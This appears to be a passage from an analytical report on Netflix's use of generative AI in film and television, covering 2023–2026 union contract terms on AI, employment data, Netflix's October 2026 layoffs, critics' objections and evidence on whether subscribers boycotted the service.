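Under the 2023 contract of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), AI can't count as a writer. A company can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell the writer if any material it hands over is AI-generated. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company also can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the fee for a rewrite, because the writer counts as the first writer.

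The new contract, which runs until 1 May 2030, keeps these terms. It also requires companies to tell the guild in writing if they license scripts, or the productions based on them, to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, according to its summary (WGA, 2026), but it isn't guaranteed a fee.

Directors settled in 2023 without a strike. Their contract required studios to assign directors' duties to a person and to consult directors before using generative AI in creative elements, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). The 2026 contract gives directors control over AI-generated footage. Studios must also tell a director during job negotiations whether and how the project will use AI (TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*). Directors get earlier and more specific notice than viewers do. Employers will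 also pay for a programme to improve directors' skills.

The studios refused to share revenue from generative models offered to the public. They argued that they didn't yet know how to earn a steady income from licences for these models and didn't want to bargain over hypothetical ones. Their description of the market was fair after Disney's deal with OpenAI collapsed.

### Actors and their replicas

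According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*, the 2023 actors' contract required producers to pay for a digital replica based on the number of days the actor would have had to work in person. Producers also needed consent, but SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer could refuse to hire someone who wouldn't agree to a replica.

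SAG-AFTRA's members approved a new agreement in 2026 that lasts until 30 June 2030, with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily (2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists its AI terms, several of which apply directly to the kinds of shots Netflix makes.

The first concerns replicas made without a scan. In the hypothetical stadium shot, software can now build a convincing double of one of the 50 extras from the crew's footage alone. The agreement makes clear that such a double has the same protections as one made from a scan.

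Another term closes a loophole in the rules on altered dialogue. Producers can use a replica to alter an actor's performance without new consent if they stay within what was scripted. "Scripted" now refers only to a script the actor received by the last day they performed the scene, so a producer can't write a new line six months later and treat it as scripted.

The agreement also sets a minimum price for replicas that the producer didn't make, such as those actors already own. The producer must pay at least the rate for a day's acting, plus residuals (payments when a work is reused) if a live performance would have earned them. Under the old contract, actors had to negotiate the price themselves.

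Fully invented performers, which the contract calls "Synthetics", are harder to regulate because they don't use anyone's likeness. Producers agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they don't intend to put a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must compare the Synthetic with what a digital replica of a real actor could do, and notify and bargain with the union.

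This promise is about intentions, and it is unclear from the summary whether a lower price counts as value, so an arbitrator may have to decide. But the damages can exceed what a human would have earned in the role. This matters because if damages were limited to the actor's wages, a producer might have little to lose by trying to replace the actor.

The definition of a Synthetic also leaves out a character with a generated face and a real actor's voice, because it covers only characters that no natural person voices.

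The exact terms on a Netflix production also depend on Netflix's stand-alone contract with SAG-AFTRA.

Actors' and writers' unions have both won the right to be told when a studio licenses their members' work for AI training. The clause won by SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, covers only licences to companies outside the studio's own group, and only for AI systems that the public can buy. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), an article by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, describes the writers' clause in much the same way. These clauses therefore probably wouldn't require Netflix to tell either union if it used a series' own footage to train InterPositive's software, which it doesn't sell.

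### Crew and animators

The contract of IATSE, the union for most film crews, runs until 31 July 2027. Some of its terms are stronger than those in the actors' contract. Employers can't require workers to consent to a body scan as a condition of employment, according to IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024). With a few exceptions, employers also have to bargain with the union over AI's impact on employees.

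Employers can require crew members to use AI, but not to write prompts in a way that displaces another employee covered by the contract. An art director could presumably refuse to generate sketches if doing so would lead the production to dismiss its union illustrator. The rule would be much less useful to an illustrator the production never hired or an artist at a non-union effects firm.

The Animation Guild's contract, ratified in December 2024, gave animators less than many of them wanted. It requires studios to notify and consult artists about AI. Animators still can't opt out of using generative AI or keep their work out of training data, *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* reported. Three members of the guild's negotiating committee opposed the contract over its AI terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite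 AI concerns* (2024).

The Animation Guild said it couldn't push for a ban because the producers would never have agreed, and because a ban would have sent work to non-union artists (TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members*). The second reason is convincing, because a studio can send drawing work abroad far more easily than it can replace a famous actor, so animators have less bargaining power than actors. That reason doesn't explain why the guild couldn't get an opt-out for individuals, though the same fear of losing work probably played a part.

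### Workers outside the agreements

VFX artists do much of the work that generative AI changes, and *The Limits of Disruption* describes their sector as largely non-unionised. In 2025, some American effects workers at Marvel and Disney and on the *Avatar* films ratified their first union contracts, which IATSE negotiated. The contracts use the AI language from the crew agreement and add protections against subcontracting and technological change, according to Gizmodo's *VFX Workers for Marvel and Disney Ratify First Union Contract*. They cover people the studios employ directly, but most effects artists work for outside firms, often for one project at a time.

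The American agreements also do little for artists abroad. Netflix made two of its three July examples in India and Brazil. IATSE's rule on prompts doesn't help an artist in Mumbai who paints out wires frame by frame. Netflix asks partners in its guidance not to replace union-covered work without approval, but that helps only where a union covers the work.

The new SAG-AFTRA contract protects actors whose voices are replicated for dubbing, but not the actors who dub them. The old contract let producers use a replica of an actor's voice to dub a performance into another language without asking. They will need the actor's consent for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. If an American star agrees to speak German through a replica, the German voice actor who usually dubs that star loses the job and has no say under the contract. Software that only adjusts the mouth on screen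 threatens dubbing actors much less, because it still needs their recordings.

American voice actors in animation have had somewhat better terms. Under the agreement described in SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024), producers had to notify the union and bargain when they used a synthetic voice instead of an actor. They also needed consent from any performer whose name they used in a prompt to generate such a voice.

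### What the job figures show

Film, television and sound jobs in California fell 29.6% between late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to Otis College. Patrick Adler and Taner Osman, who did the research, concluded that AI wasn't the cause.

The researchers took job counts from unemployment insurance records and attributed the change to the US economy, each industry's performance nationwide, and factors specific to California. For example, if film jobs fell 15% across the country and 30% in California, they would attribute the extra 15 points to factors specific to California. The state lost about 114,000 jobs across all creative industries, including fashion and advertising, and half of those losses were due to these state-specific factors.

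This calculation can't rule out AI as a cause, because if studios everywhere replaced artists with software, the losses would appear in the nationwide part. The researchers got better evidence by comparing occupations. Using three measures of how exposed each job is to AI, they found that the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than the state's economy. Writers and artists gained jobs, while actors and dancers, who seem less exposed, lost them.

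That is good evidence against mass replacement up to 2025, but weaker evidence about effects artists. "Artists" is a broad group, and most of them don't make films. The exposure measures date from 2021 to 2024, and at least one is about language models, so they may not reflect what video generators can do. Unemployment insurance records also generally leave out self-employed people, and half of the 12 effects artists interviewed for *The Limits of Disruption* freelanced at least part of the time.

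The study is also out of date on Netflix. Otis College cited an earlier shareholder letter as evidence that Netflix was using AI mainly for advertising and merchandising. Three months after the study came out, Netflix reported using generative AI in about 300 titles.

Film and sound companies in Los Angeles County lost 6,700 jobs in the year to May 2026, according to state data reported by People Matters. The report presents the loss alongside claims that AI is replacing whole layers of production, but the figure alone doesn't show whether AI caused it.

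VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* reports that effects and animation worldwide grew 9.3% in the second half of 2024 and shrank 7.6% in the first half of 2025, a net rise of 1% over the year. These swings look more like the result of projects starting and finishing than of software steadily replacing people. But the figures stop in mid-2025, just before Netflix told investors about its first generated shot.

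Interviews in *The Limits of Disruption* help to explain why the tools hadn't had more effect by then. Senior figures said AI would take over rotoscoping, the tedious job of tracing moving objects frame by frame, and one experienced artist said it could do about 75% of the job. But the two junior artists in the study were still rotoscoping all day. Many artists were too frustrated with the state of the industry to take part, so the study may have missed those worst affected.

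There is less evidence about animation. In a 2024 HarrisX survey, 55% of entertainment workers expected AI to have a major impact on animators within two years, according to Cartoon Brew's *Animation Jobs in the Age of AI*. Those two years have passed, but the survey measured expectations and can't be converted into a number of lost jobs. According to People Matters, some creators report savings of up to 90% on animation projects. If savings of that size were typical and came mostly from wages, animators would need roughly ten times as many projects to keep the same amount of work.

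American job statistics don't separate concept artists or dubbing actors from larger occupations, so the best evidence on concept art also comes from interviews. *The Limits of Disruption* quotes the owner of an effects studio, who said that AI-generated designs had helped win a client's approval, but that artists then had to rebuild everything properly in 3D, which created more work. A 3D animator told Otis College that they worried about unknowingly copying someone's work if they used AI for ideas. These accounts explain why some studios still need people to draw, but they don't show how many concept artists got fewer commissions because directors generated images first.

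### Fewer commissions, cheaper places and mergers

Most of the fall in film employment has causes other than AI. In the "Peak TV" years, streaming services lost huge amounts of money competing to make new series, and then cut their budgets. The WGA also says a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of writing jobs. The 2023 strikes stopped a lot of production for months, which hurt crews and effects artists who weren't on strike.

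Productions have also left California for cheaper places. According to Otis College, prices in California are about 11% above the national average, and housing costs are more than 50% above it. In response to the departures, the directors' union got studio executives to promise to lobby Congress for a federal tax credit. Subsidies in other countries can also move VFX jobs abroad quickly, even without any new software.

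Mergers are a more recent cause. Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery closed in early October 2026, so these job counts don't include its effects. A merged company needs only one legal department, and it may order fewer series than two separate companies did, which would reduce work for everyone who makes them.

These causes overlap. A producer whose budget has shrunk has more reason to try generative AI, and a firm that has already lost half its commissions may use it to avoid replacing people who leave. But a VFX firm could distinguish the causes fairly well using its own bids and timesheets. If it receives fewer orders and each shot takes as long as before, commissioning is the problem. If orders hold steady while hours per shot fall, the tools are the more likely cause. Netflix could publish orders and hours per shot for the effects companies it owns, but it hasn't.

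### Artists' abilities and artists' jobs

Netflix argues that generative AI lets filmmakers do things they couldn't afford before. Sarandos has pointed out that the whole budget of *Pedro Páramo* was about the same as the effects budget of *The Irishman*, an earlier Netflix film, and that both films made actors look younger. The films differ in scale, so this isn't a fair test of the software. Still, a Mexican production with that budget could hardly have used the methods of *The Irishman*, and *Pedro Páramo* did provide work for artists.

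Many artists accept that the tools are useful but doubt that they themselves will benefit. Workers told Otis College that employers responded to any time saved by asking for more work on tighter schedules. One animator described this as an "arms race". A creative director's boss told them that at some point they "just have to say it's good enough", which the director considered the greatest danger of AI. A video editor kept quiet about using AI for fear of seeming "expendable". Such secrecy is also a problem for Netflix, whose rules depend on people reporting what they use.

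The unions also object to how developers trained the models, and that objection would remain even if the tools made every artist more productive. In December 2024 the writers' union asked Netflix and six other companies in a letter to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. In October 2026 it joined the actors' and directors' unions in a court brief supporting The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft.

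Netflix and the artists disagree most clearly about junior jobs. A video editor told Otis College, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and said the employer had suggested AI tools instead. None of the people interviewed for the study described AI as replacing an entire role, and according to the study, the loss of entry-level jobs isn't yet happening at scale. But the assistant's job is gone, even if the editor now does some of the tasks. Assistants also learn by sitting beside experienced editors, so if the industry stops hiring them, it may save money for years but end up with nobody to promote.

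Experienced artists can sometimes find work helping to train AI systems. Seale (2026), in *VFX artists sound the alarm*, reports that Meta has been recruiting effects specialists for this work, which some fear will speed up the industry's decline. An artist between projects who turned down the work wouldn't stop Meta from hiring someone else.

### Netflix's layoffs in October 2026

On 14 October, four days after the panel in Busan, Netflix told employees it would cut about 6% of its workforce. It had about 16,000 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so it is cutting nearly 1,000 jobs in its biggest round of layoffs in years, according to ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026).

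Sarandos and his co-chief executive, Greg Peters, attributed the cuts to "organizational changes" in a memo to staff. They wrote that business was strong but Netflix had to be "disciplined" about where it put people and resources. CBS News' *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows* quotes them saying continued investment meant "making focused choices across the business". The quoted passages don't mention AI, and Netflix declined to comment further.

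The cuts fall mainly on the product, technology, legal and human resources teams. AI may have contributed, since programmers and lawyers now use it heavily, but there is no evidence that it did, and slowing revenue growth is a simpler explanation. Ortutay and Chapman reported that Netflix also replaced its content chief that week, so it was reorganising in other ways too.

The layoffs show even less about the people who make Netflix's effects, because most of them work for other companies, such as Picma and FOLKS on *Brasil 70*. If they lose work to generative AI, the losses will appear on those companies' payrolls, while losses among freelancers won't appear on any payroll.

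## The backlash and whether it affected Netflix

Most of the press reaction came from columnists, one of whom suggested a boycott. No organised campaign with a petition or a named leader seems to have followed either the July letter or the October panel. The available evidence suggests that few subscribers left after July, and it is too early to tell how many left after the October panel.

### Who objected and what they wanted

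Lucy Buglass of TechRadar wrote on 17 July that she had "never been more disappointed". She said decisions like this would make her favour other streaming services, but she didn't ask readers to cancel Netflix.

In Salon's *Netflix is turning your brain to mush* (23 July 2026), Coleman Spilde accused Netflix of caring more about money than about its viewers or the art of filmmaking, but he didn't call for a boycott.

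The boycott suggestion came on 25 July, in Tom May's Creative Bloq article *Hate generative AI? Maybe it's time to boycott Netflix*. May, who had already criticised Netflix's AI effects in a 2025 column, recommended Apple TV, Paramount+ and Disney+ instead. He didn't set a date for cancelling or say what Netflix could do to win people back.

In October, Dennis Perkins of The A.V. Club complained about lost jobs, harm to the environment and the lack of a list of titles. He didn't suggest a boycott. Some people on social media probably urged others to cancel their subscriptions, but nobody seems to have published a count of such posts. Artists and their unions have mostly taken their objections to employers and AI developers, through contracts and court cases.

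Buglass and May were also angry that Netflix had cancelled *The Boroughs*, a science fiction drama, after one season. May pointed out that it had a 96% score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. If either of them gave up Netflix, it would be hard to say how much of the decision was about AI.

May conceded that Netflix's rivals weren't "spotless" on AI, but argued that none had published a number close to 300. That is a weak reason to switch, because no rival seems to have published a comparable count. Disney used an AI-generated title sequence in *Secret Invasion*, so moving to Disney+ doesn't guarantee less AI. If studios lose subscribers for disclosing how many productions use AI, they will have a good reason to keep the number private.

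### Lost work

Perkins wrote that Kang Yun-sung, the director on the Busan panel, promoted a 40% saving without mentioning the jobs that would be lost. This is a little unfair, because Kang warned on the same panel that automation could mean fewer workers.

Sarandos describes the technology as "real people doing real work with better tools", according to Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026). He can also point to shots that productions would otherwise have cut, because the artists who worked on them replaced nobody.

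But those are only some of the shots. In Bayes Business School's *Netflix's AI moment*, Simone Ferriani, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked whether AI was there to empower people or replace them. It can do both on one production. Job figures up to 2025 don't show mass replacement, though some junior work has disappeared. The critics' worry is reasonable, but nobody has shown how many jobs Netflix's 300 titles created or removed.

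### Training on artists' work

One of the strongest objections is to how developers trained the models, but the columnists say little about it. An illustrator whose pictures helped to train an image generator may have received no payment and had no chance to refuse.

Netflix's rules don't address the objection to AI models learning from artists' work. The conditions Willison quoted keep Netflix's own footage out of training and protect artists from close copies, but a model can learn from an illustrator's work without producing a close copy.

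The best reply is Ben Affleck's statement that InterPositive filmed its own dataset for its first model. If InterPositive built all its later models on footage it had permission to use, the objection wouldn't apply to them, but it still applies to the outside video models that Eyeline uses. Courts may decide that training those models was legal, but artists could still reasonably consider it unfair.

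### Poorer images

Spilde would "rather see an empty-feeling shot than something filled out by AI". He dislikes the "uncanny perfection" of AI-altered scenes, not errors like extra fingers or melting faces, so better software wouldn't satisfy him. Much of his objection would also apply to the digital crowds that artists have made for decades without generative AI.

He also points out that many PBS documentaries have depicted revolutionary America without AI. This is a good argument that a history series doesn't need generated battles, but it doesn't show that the ones in *The American Experiment* look bad. Even POV Magazine's hostile critic found little wrong with them.

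Spilde is more persuasive about money. Sarandos said productions couldn't have afforded the missing shots, and Spilde replied that Netflix could pay for longer schedules but doesn't want to. *Netflix postQ* (Ansari and Savla, 2026) reports that Netflix expected $12.5 billion in free cash flow this year, which is the cash left after it pays for its operations and investments. If the battles would have cost $4 million by conventional means, that is about 0.03% of the free cash flow. The production may have been unable to afford them, but Netflix sets its productions' budgets.

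### Environmental cost

Perkins calls AI "environment-destroying" but gives no figures, and Netflix hasn't published the energy use of its AI-generated shots. A rough calculation can still show the scale.

If the makers of *The American Experiment* generated 50 versions of each of about 200 shots, and each version used one kilowatt-hour of electricity, the total would be 10,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a year. Conventional computer graphics also use a lot of electricity. If the 200 shots lasted five seconds each, they would contain 24,000 frames, and rendering each frame for two hours on a 400-watt computer would take about 19,000 kilowatt-hours in total. Staging the battles would also use energy, because hundreds of people and their costumes would have to be transported.

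These inputs are guesses and could be wrong by a factor of ten. They also leave out the energy used to train the model. Because generated shots are cheap, productions may order more of them, which would raise the total. Still, there is no good evidence that a generated battle does more environmental harm than a conventional one. The objection is stronger against the AI industry's data centres as a whole.

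### Concealment

Perkins complained that AI was "seeping into what you watch without your knowledge". Netflix can reply that it announced the figure of 300 itself in a public letter. Even May, who wanted people to consider leaving Netflix, told readers the number was "not a rumour" because Netflix had published it.

Netflix has named only a few of the roughly 300 productions that used generative AI, so the total doesn't help viewers decide what to watch. Of the complaints about Netflix itself, the one about this lack of disclosure has the most evidence behind it, and Netflix could address it without giving up the technology.

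### Whether subscribers left

Netflix stopped publishing subscriber numbers in 2025 (Morningstar, *Netflix Earnings*, 2026), so outsiders have to rely on estimates and on what Netflix chooses to disclose.

The usual measure is monthly churn, the number of cancellations in a month divided by the number of subscribers at the end of the previous month. The research company Antenna estimates US churn from sources such as bank records and purchase receipts. Netflix's churn was 2% in May 2026 and had been there for 12 months, according to MediaPost's *Netflix Monthly Subscriber Churn Still Lowest At 2%* (2026). Disney+ had the next lowest, at 3%.

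These figures predate the July letter, so they are only a baseline. MediaPost also gives an industry estimate of 89.6 million US subscribers. At 2% churn, about 1.8 million cancel in an ordinary month, so many stories of people leaving Netflix would be normal.

A small boycott might not show up in Antenna's published cancellation rates, which are often rounded to a whole percent. If the true rate was 2.0%, it would take about 450,000 extra cancellations in a month to raise it to 2.5%, which rounds to 3%.

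On the July call, chief financial officer Spencer Neumann said Netflix continued to see "healthy acquisition and retention trends", according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Netflix Inc Earnings Call* (2026). He spoke on the day of the letter, before subscribers had time to react.

The third-quarter results are much more useful because they cover the 11 weeks after the letter. EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that churn was lower than a year earlier, worldwide and in the US, and lower than Netflix had forecast. Netflix did not give the churn rate, but a listed company takes a serious legal risk if it misleads investors about something this important.

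Third-quarter revenue doesn't suggest that the backlash caused Netflix to lose a large number of members. On 16 July, before any of the columns appeared, Netflix forecast revenue of $12.86 billion for the quarter. It later reported $12.87 billion, up 12% from a year earlier. A large and unexpected loss of members should have pushed revenue below the forecast.

A modest loss of subscribers wouldn't have been visible in Netflix's revenue. If a million Americans on a $20-a-month plan had cancelled at the start of August and missed two payments each, Netflix would have lost $40 million, or 0.3% of the quarter's revenue, which a small change in exchange rates could hide. Price increases also raise revenue, though Netflix said that membership had grown too.

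Before the results, however, the analytics company Apptopia estimated that churn among US app users had risen. But according to EconoTimes, Apptopia counts users as churned if they stop opening the app for 30 days, whether or not they cancel. Some of them may have been watching less while still paying, which fits investors' concerns about viewing hours.

Tom's Guide surveyed 682 readers for *What would it take for you to cancel Netflix?*, published in August. Of those, 76.4% had Netflix, and 38.9% named it as the service they would never cancel. The readers chose to take part, and a single survey can't show whether loyalty had fallen since July.

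Netflix therefore probably didn't lose many members over AI between July and September, though it could have lost tens of thousands. The third quarter ended ten days before the panel in Busan, so these results don't cover October.

### Price rises

Netflix also raised its prices in 2026. Its Standard plan now costs nearly $20 a month and the version with ads costs $8.99, according to Tom's Guide's *Netflix Report Card 2026* (2026). Someone already unhappy about the price might cancel after reading about AI, and would be leaving for both reasons.

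Antenna estimates that Netflix's monthly churn rose from 1.6% to 1.8% when it raised two prices in October 2023, then fell to 1.7% the next month. With today's number of US subscribers, a rise of 0.2 percentage points would mean about 180,000 extra cancellations a month. A boycott of that size would be very hard to distinguish from the effect of a price rise.

A price rise can also hide the effect of a boycott. If Netflix expected many people to cancel over the price and fewer did, total cancellations could be lower than forecast even though some members left over AI. Netflix said the response to this year's price increases matched its expectations, which makes this less likely.

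### The Disney boycott of 2025

A successful boycott looks quite different in the data. In September 2025, Disney's network ABC suspended the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel for six days over comments about the man accused of killing the activist Charlie Kirk. People threatened to cancel Disney's streaming services in protest. Antenna's estimates of monthly churn appear in TheWrap's *Disney+ and Hulu Cancellation Rates Doubled Amid Jimmy Kimmel Suspension Saga*:

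| Service | August 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disney+ | 4% | 8% |
| Hulu (owned by Disney) | 5% | 10% |
| HBO Max | 7% | 9% |
| Apple TV+ | 6% | 7% |
| Discovery+ | 6% | 6% |
| Netflix | 2% | 2% |

Disney+ had about 3 million cancellations, compared with an average of 1.2 million in the previous three months. Hulu had 4.1 million, compared with 1.9 million. Together, the two services had about 4 million more cancellations than usual, although a person who dropped both would count twice.

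The boycott probably didn't cause all of the cancellations. Churn also rose at HBO Max and Apple TV+, which had nothing to do with Kimmel, and Disney had announced a price rise at about the same time, which MediaPost suggested as another explanation. Antenna declined to attribute the cancellations solely to the suspension. An insider told TheWrap that Disney's own figures were lower and that some subscribers had come back. But StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?* (2025) reports that Disney+ churn had mostly stayed between 3% and 4% for a year, so the jump to 8% was far outside its normal range.

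The effect didn't last. By May 2026, Disney+ was at 3% and Hulu at 4%.

Netflix almost certainly did not face a reaction on the scale of the Kimmel boycott from July to September. If its US churn had doubled for one month after the July letter, about 1.8 million more people than usual would have cancelled, and average churn for the quarter would have been about 2.7%. Netflix could hardly then have reported an improvement on the previous year, when Antenna put churn at 2% in both August and September.

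Boycotts can affect Netflix. In July 2024, its co-founder Reed Hastings endorsed Kamala Harris for president and gave her campaign $7 million, and supporters of Donald Trump called for a boycott. Antenna found that churn nearly tripled, peaking on 26 July, according to EMARKETER's *Netflix cancellations soar following Hastings' political pronouncement*. Churn had fallen to 1.8% by September, so even a sharp reaction can disappear from the monthly figures quickly.

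Both of those boycotts concerned a well-known person and a political dispute that was in the news every day. The Kimmel protesters also had a simple demand, to put him back on the air. The critics of Netflix's AI use had no comparable person, dispute or demand, and some wanted Netflix to change its whole approach to making television.

### Why the share price is a poor measure

*Netflix stock hits a 52-week low after earnings* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Netflix's shares fell 8% to 9% in after-hours trading on 16 July. They fell within hours of the letter, before any of the columns appeared. The shares had also lost about a third of their value since April.

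Analysts had other explanations for the fall. Morningstar thought the biggest reason was Netflix's decision to publish its viewing reports once a year instead of twice. Netflix said it wanted to keep the focus on revenue and profit (quoted in Thurrott's *Netflix Revenues Jump 13 Percent But Warning Signs Emerge*, 2026), but investors were already worried about viewing. PPC Land (2026) attributed the fall to the forecast of 11.7% revenue growth for the third quarter. Ansari and Savla also pointed to advertising revenue of $618 million, 7.2% below what analysts had expected.

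The letter also contained the AI figure, so the figure's effect on the share price can't be separated from the effects of everything else. Any effect it had that evening may well have been positive, because Sarandos presented the technology to investors as a way to work faster and more cheaply.

Netflix's shares fell 4.1% to $65.90 after it published its third-quarter results on October 20. Ortutay and Chapman attributed the fall to worries about slowing growth and a lower advertising forecast, which Netflix had cut from about $3 billion to $2.7 billion. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Netflix had also postponed launching its ad-supported plan in 15 more countries. Revenue grew 11.8%, the slowest rate since the third quarter of 2023, according to *Netflix Explains How It Will Fix Its Growth Problem* (Cheng and Manfredi, 2026).

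A year earlier, people also mistakenly blamed a backlash for a fall in Netflix's shares. Elon Musk urged his followers to cancel Netflix on 1 October 2025, and the shares fell nearly 7% after the company reported results later that month. IBTimes UK's *Netflix Plunges Nearly 7% After Earnings Miss* (2025) attributed the fall to weak earnings and a Brazilian tax charge, and found no public data on the effect of Musk's campaign.

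The first trading day after the Busan panel, Monday 12 October, would be a slightly better test, since Netflix didn't announce its layoffs until the 14th. Someone could compare its share price movement that day with those of other media companies, but the result would show what investors expected subscribers to do, which may differ from what subscribers did.

### What would reveal a boycott

Daily cancellation figures would be the most useful data. A boycott should cause cancellations to jump within days of 16 July, 25 July or 10 October, while a price rise should cause a jump when members get the notice or the higher bill. Rivals' figures for the same days would help rule out causes that affect every service, such as the end of the summer holidays.

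The data should also show how many subscribers came back, because Antenna calculates net churn by subtracting the month's resubscriptions from its cancellations and dividing the result by the number of subscribers. In September 2024, Netflix had gross churn of 1.8% and net churn of 1.0%, so returning members offset about 44% of the cancellations. A two-week protest would raise gross churn much more than net churn over the following months.

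The service people choose after leaving Netflix is weaker evidence of the backlash's effect. Nearly a third of people who drop a streaming service buy another within 30 days, according to The Desk's *Antenna* (2026). In subscription data, someone who followed May's advice and moved to Apple TV would look the same as someone who had finished a Netflix series and wanted to watch *Severance*.

Netflix could learn why subscribers leave by asking them when they cancel and letting them choose more than one reason, since a person may be annoyed about AI, the price and *The Boroughs*. It could then compare the answers from before and after each announcement. Netflix's fourth-quarter results, due in January 2027, will be the first to cover the weeks after the Busan panel, but unless they include something like this, they will show whether churn changed but not why.
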